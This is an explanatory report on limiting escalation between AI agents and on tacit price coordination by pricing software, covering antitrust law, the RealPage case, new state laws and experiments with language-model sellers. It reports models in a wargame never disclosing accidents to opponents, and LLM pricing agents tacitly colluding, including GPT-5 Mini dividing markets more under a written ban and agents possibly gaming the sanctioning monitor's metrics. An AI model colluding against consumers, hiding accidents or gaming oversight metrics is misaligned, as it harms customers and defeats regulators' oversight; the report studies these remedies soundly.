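No exchange can impose a pause on states, so they have to agree on one. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct line for written messages. They used it in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for the start of an attack.

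A hotline helps only if the other side answers and believes the message. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. A hotline between AI agents would have similar problems. The option to send messages reduced the number of wars in Chupilkin's game, but Payne's models never told their opponents about accidents even though they could. Operators could have software outside the model send accident notices automatically. However, a company that did this alone would admit faults that its rivals don't disclose, and a dishonest rival could send false notices to cover deliberate attacks.

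The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to prevent clashes between American and Soviet warships and aircraft, which had been harassing one another. Some ships had collided. The agreement required both sides to keep clear, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two navies met every year to review complaints, and neither had to give up any ships.

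The agreement addressed inadvertent escalation directly by setting out for each captain which acts the other side would consider dangerous. Serious incidents became rarer, although relations were also improving in the early 1970s. The agreement could not stop deliberate incidents, such as in 1988, when Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

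*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes a similar agreement on how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles should behave near those of other countries. Software could follow a rule about minimum distance more consistently than a nervous crew. But a rival that knew the rule could exploit it, such as by repeatedly steering at an unmanned ship that always gives way. A state that adopted such rules alone would run this risk without making the other side's behavior much more predictable. The proposal has not yet been tested with autonomous systems, and the 1972 agreement succeeded partly because officers could discuss what had gone wrong.

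Fujimoto and Benz class such arrangements as confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits on weapons. These measures matter for AI because limits on it are hard to check. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could use neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, but no instrument can show whether a drone's software will wait for human approval, and an overnight update could change whether it does. A rule about visible behaviour, such as keeping a certain distance, is easier to verify.

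### Keeping people in control

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 that people will make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents endorsed the principle together in November 2024. A country that adopts it alone will respond more slowly, but this matters little if its missiles would survive a first strike, for example because they are on submarines.

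Requiring a person's approval damps a conflict only if that person has time to doubt the machine and an independent way to check it, as the officers on duty in 1979 had. The promises barely address AI in the warning systems that would inform the decision, and they do not cover conventional or cyber attacks that could lead to a nuclear crisis. Outsiders also have no good way to verify them.

Rules on other autonomous weapons have moved slowly. The main talks take place under a UN convention on conventional weapons, whose members normally decide by consensus. Before the members' conference in November 2026, the committee chair proposed that negotiators complete a draft treaty by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots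 counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

On 21 November, governments agreed to start developing international rules but left open whether they would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from major arms producers such as the United States and Russia. They have reason to be reluctant, because a state whose weapons wait for human approval may lose the faster exchanges to rivals whose weapons do not.

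If the rules eventually require a person to approve each attack, they could slow the rapid exchanges that Scharre calls flash wars. They would need to cover retaliation as well as first strikes, because an automatic response to a false alarm can start one just as easily. Rules about weapons would also probably leave out most cyber agents, whose exchanges can be the fastest.

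## What breaks up price coordination that nobody agreed to?

Competition law seldom breaks up this kind of coordination, because it targets agreements, and programs that keep prices high just by reacting to each other have not made one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies only if sellers agreed. According to Perkins Coie's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing*, a law firm's guide to recent legislation, parallel prices alone are not enough. A plaintiff needs evidence of an agreement, or "plus factors" that suggest the sellers did not decide independently.

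EU law also bans concerted practices, in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. A concerted practice still requires direct or indirect contact, and EU courts have long held that a company may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. Two retailers whose separate programs learn to match each other at a high price are therefore probably acting lawfully in both places.

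### Should the law reach programs that never agreed?

*Virtual Competition* (2016), by the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, describes four ways software can keep prices high. A program can carry out a cartel that people have agreed on, or rivals can leave their pricing to one common supplier. Existing law can deal with the first and sometimes the second. Rivals can also separately adopt programs that react to each other in predictable ways, or programs can learn on their own that high prices are profitable. Ezrachi and Stucke argue that the law is poorly prepared for these last two cases, although software may bring high prices to markets where human sellers could not have sustained them.

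In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed making it illegal for a pricing program to reward a rival for a high price and punish it for a low one. Courts look for evidence of an agreement, such as messages and meetings, partly because they cannot see a manager's intentions. But a program's rule for reacting to rivals is in its code, where investigators can test it. Researchers would first run learning programs in simulated markets to find which features appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. A seller whose program had those features would be liable even if it had never contacted a rival.

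The main objection is that such a ban could penalize ordinary reactions to rivals' prices. In Wu and Zeevi's example market, a seller that cares only about this round's profit charges 1.25 plus 0.2 times its rival's price. If the rival cuts its price by 50 cents, this seller cuts its own by 10 cents, which is good for customers. A court would have to know the seller's costs and demand to tell such a reaction from a price cut meant to punish the rival.

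Sellers would also struggle to comply, because high prices can depend on which two programs are competing, as they did in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. A seller could test its program, find nothing wrong, and still face a fine after a rival updated its own.

Some competition authorities can already act without blaming anyone. After a market investigation, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can order changes to how a market works even if no company broke the law. Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. Such powers suit unintended coordination better than a new offence would. A mistaken order to change a program's settings does limited harm, while the threat of fines could deter sellers from responding to a rival's price cut. Harrington's ban would be fair mainly where a seller wrote the punishment into the rule, or saw it in testing and used the program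 anyway.

### When rivals share one vendor

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage gathered confidential data from competing landlords, such as signed leases and renewal offers, and used it to recommend rents to each of them. Rules called "guardrails" overrode the software's usual calculations in ways that tended to raise rents. According to the complaint, competing landlords also discussed pricing strategies at user meetings.

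The U.S. Department of Justice treated the software licences as agreements. In a July 2026 filing about Willow Bridge, one of the landlords, it argued that landlords understood that using the software was likely to align their prices. The argument is weaker if the vendor does not pool its clients' confidential data. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that licensed pricing software from a single vendor. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the hotels shared confidential data through the software.

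Under its settlement with the government, RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' nonpublic data to recommend rents. It may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. If the software limits how far a rent can change, the limit must be the same for increases and cuts. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

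A judge approved the deal in May 2026 (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). The deal did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case continued, according to WSOC-TV. In a separate class action by renters, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). The defendants who settled that case also deny wrongdoing, so none of these settlements determines whether the software was illegal.

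The settlement removes a shared source of secret information, but RealPage's software may still use public data. Two landlords with separate programs could also read each other's advertised rents and react to them, as German petrol stations do with posted prices. The settlement would not stop such programs from learning to retaliate.

### What the new state laws reach

Four states have passed laws on pricing software that uses competitors' data. DLA Piper's *From rent to retail* (2026) and Perkins Coie compare them.

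| Law | Status in December 2026 | Industries | What it prohibits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 325 | In force since January 2026 | All | Using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its prices |
| New York, S7882 | In force since December 2025 | Rental housing | Knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that coordinates landlords |
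| Connecticut, HB 8002 | In force since January 2026 | Rental housing | Setting rents with software that uses rivals' nonpublic data |
| New Jersey, FAIR Act | Takes effect in July 2027 | Rental housing | Setting rents with software that pools landlords' nonpublic data or learned from it |

RealPage sued to block New York's law, arguing that it violates free speech. In February 2026 it was opposing the state's request to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *RealPage, Inc. v. James*.

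AB 325 is the broadest of the four. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as any method "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to influence a price. If two retailers build agents on the same language model and feed them each other's advertised prices, the agents might meet this definition. But the retailers would break the law only if they also conspired or if one coerced another. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that AB 325 may therefore add little to what California already banned.

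Under AB 325, a complaint also has to show only that a conspiracy is plausible, and it doesn't need facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. This change may matter more in practice, because more cases could reach the stage where plaintiffs can demand internal records, which might include a program's code and test results. Plaintiffs would still have to prove a conspiracy at trial.

None of the four laws clearly covers separately built programs that coordinate without a common vendor. Perkins Coie notes that these programs are not the focus of the new laws, though future legislation could address them. New York's law may come closest, because it makes no exception for public data. It might apply to a landlord's own program that sets rents by analysing several rivals' advertised prices.

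In September 2026 California also passed AB 1776, which lets prosecutors pursue a single dominant company for anticompetitive conduct (Dillard, 2026, *Newsom signs California antitrust law targeting dominant companies*). The law could conceivably apply to a dominant retailer that uses faster pricing to coerce its rivals, but it is very unlikely to apply to two neighbouring petrol stations.

### Rewarding the seller that cuts its price

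A marketplace can weaken price coordination without proving anything about the sellers' pricing programs. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest, 2023) examines rules under which a marketplace shows a seller to more customers if the seller cuts its price.

The most effective kind of rule also protects a seller after it undercuts its rival. In the earlier example, each seller earns 10 a round at the high price, and one that undercuts earns 18 once and then 4 a round in the price war that follows. Suppose the marketplace gives the top position to the seller that undercuts and lets it stay there while its price remains low, even if its rival matches it. If that position is worth 12 a round, undercutting is more profitable than keeping the high price, however patient the sellers are, because the rival can no longer punish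 it.

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest showed mathematically that such rules can work even against infinitely patient sellers who want to collude. In simulations with Q-learning programs, the rules could benefit customers and the marketplace, but this sometimes required the marketplace to consider past prices and treat sellers unequally. Hiding some sellers also gives customers less choice, and a marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale may not want lower prices. The evidence comes from theory and simulations.

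### Limits on when and how programs may react

MacKay and Weinstein (2022) proposed regulating pricing programs directly, including how often they may change prices and whether they may use rivals' prices. If all sellers must set their prices at the same moment, a fast seller loses its advantage. In the earlier example of unequal speed, prices would fall from 1.63 and 1.58 to the competitive price of 1.56.

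Limits on the timing of price changes are much less useful against coordination sustained by the threat of retaliation. In the example where high prices hold if the discount factor is at least 0.57, the sellers who value a dollar of profit a year from now at 50 cents would find undercutting profitable only if rivals needed about ten months or longer to respond, since 0.5^(9.7/12) ≈ 0.57. A rule that allows one price change a day would therefore make almost no difference.

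Such a rule can even help sellers coordinate. Since 2001, petrol stations in Western Australia have had to announce the next day's prices and keep them for 24 hours. The economists David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found in *Learning to Coordinate* (2019) that stations in Perth gradually settled into a shared pattern of weekly price jumps, led by BP, and that their margins rose. People made these pricing decisions, but programs could read the same published prices.

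A ban on using rivals' prices would address retaliation more directly, because a program cannot retaliate against a price cut it has no data on. But programs that don't account for rivals can end up with high prices by mistake, as in Wu and Zeevi's simulations. A ban would also stop a new seller from automatically undercutting an expensive rival. A narrower ban on resetting, in which repricing programs regularly raise prices to prompt rivals to follow, would have fewer side effects.

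### Sanctions for language-model sellers

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules could stop language models from coordinating in a Cournot market, where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. Two sellers could each make two products. Without talking, they could divide the market by each making mostly one product and leaving the other to their rival.

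The study had three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the sellers had no rules against coordination. In the second, their instructions banned it. The third used a governance graph, a public document listing the standings a seller could have (active, warned, fined or suspended) and what would move it from one standing to another, including back to a better one. A program checked the market data each round and applied the sanctions. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and could reach 100%.

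For such a system to deter a seller that cares only about profit, the chance of a sanction times its cost must at least equal the gain from coordinating. If coordinating earns an extra 100 and is sanctioned half the time, the sanction has to cost at least 200.

Market division averaged 3.10 on a scale from 0 to 4 without rules, 3.02 with the written ban and 1.82 with the governance graph. It was severe in 50%, 44% and 6% of runs, respectively. The governance graph reduced market division for all six combinations of models, three of which paired models from different companies. The written ban did not work reliably, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the ban than without it.

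These differences are large, but the test favoured the governance graph. The program based its sanctions largely on the same measures the researchers used to score the results, which were how much each seller specialised and how much of each product came from one seller. The agents may have learned to stay within limits on those measures rather than to compete in general. They also received a notice about their standing each round, so the fines may not explain the whole effect. The sanctions did not fully deter the agents, since the program still imposed 427 fines, almost five per run.

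In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tried other remedies on two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in Fish and colleagues' pricing market. Garra ran each remedy seven times with each of the two original sets of instructions, one stressing profitability and the other experimentation. The price index in the table is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price, "profitability" instructions | Price index, "profitability" instructions | Average price, "experiment" instructions |
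|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 0.24 | 1.45 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 1.43 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 1.29 |

The damages remedy draws on a 2005 model by Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. In each round, Garra's program estimated the chance that a regulator would detect the high prices, multiplied it by the seller's accumulated overcharge, and deducted the result from the seller's profit. The agents received only the reduced profit figure, with no explanation of the deduction.

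Adding a third seller lowered prices the most, but it also lowered the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.38, so part of its effect was ordinary competition. A regulator would also have to find or create a real company to be that seller. The ranking of the other remedies is tentative because it rests on one model and only seven runs per condition.

The choice of instructions mattered more than the warning or the damages. Without any remedy, agents whose instructions encouraged them to experiment charged 33 cents less than the others, and slightly less than the competitive price. But a company has no reason to choose these instructions if it earns less with them.

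Real damages also come much later than in Garra's experiment. The renters' settlement covers leases going back to October 2018, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, and the court approved it eight years later. An agent that sees only its recent profits would not respond to such a penalty unless its owner deducted the expected cost from those profits in advance. To calculate that cost, the owner would need to know roughly the competitive price, as Garra's program did.

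### Who has to answer for the price

Existing law holds companies responsible if they agreed to coordinate prices, including a vendor that organised the agreement. AB 325 likewise covers both users and distributors of a shared algorithm. Harrington's ban would apply to the seller that deploys the program. Most sellers cannot test the software they buy, so they would probably demand guarantees from the vendor, which knows the design and chooses the default settings.

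None of these approaches puts the main responsibility on the company that trained the language model. That is reasonable as long as one sentence in the deployer's instructions can determine whether prices are high or competitive, but it would be less so if a model kept prices high whatever its instructions.

A marketplace is better placed than any single seller to break up price coordination, because it sees all the prices and can change how it ranks products. Under a governance graph, it would also decide who pays a fine. Some marketplaces sell their own goods, so they would be fining their competitors, and sellers would need a way to appeal to someone independent.

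Petrol stations have no such marketplace, but Germany's competition authority already receives every price change. Since 2023 it has also been able to order remedies without first proving that anyone agreed.
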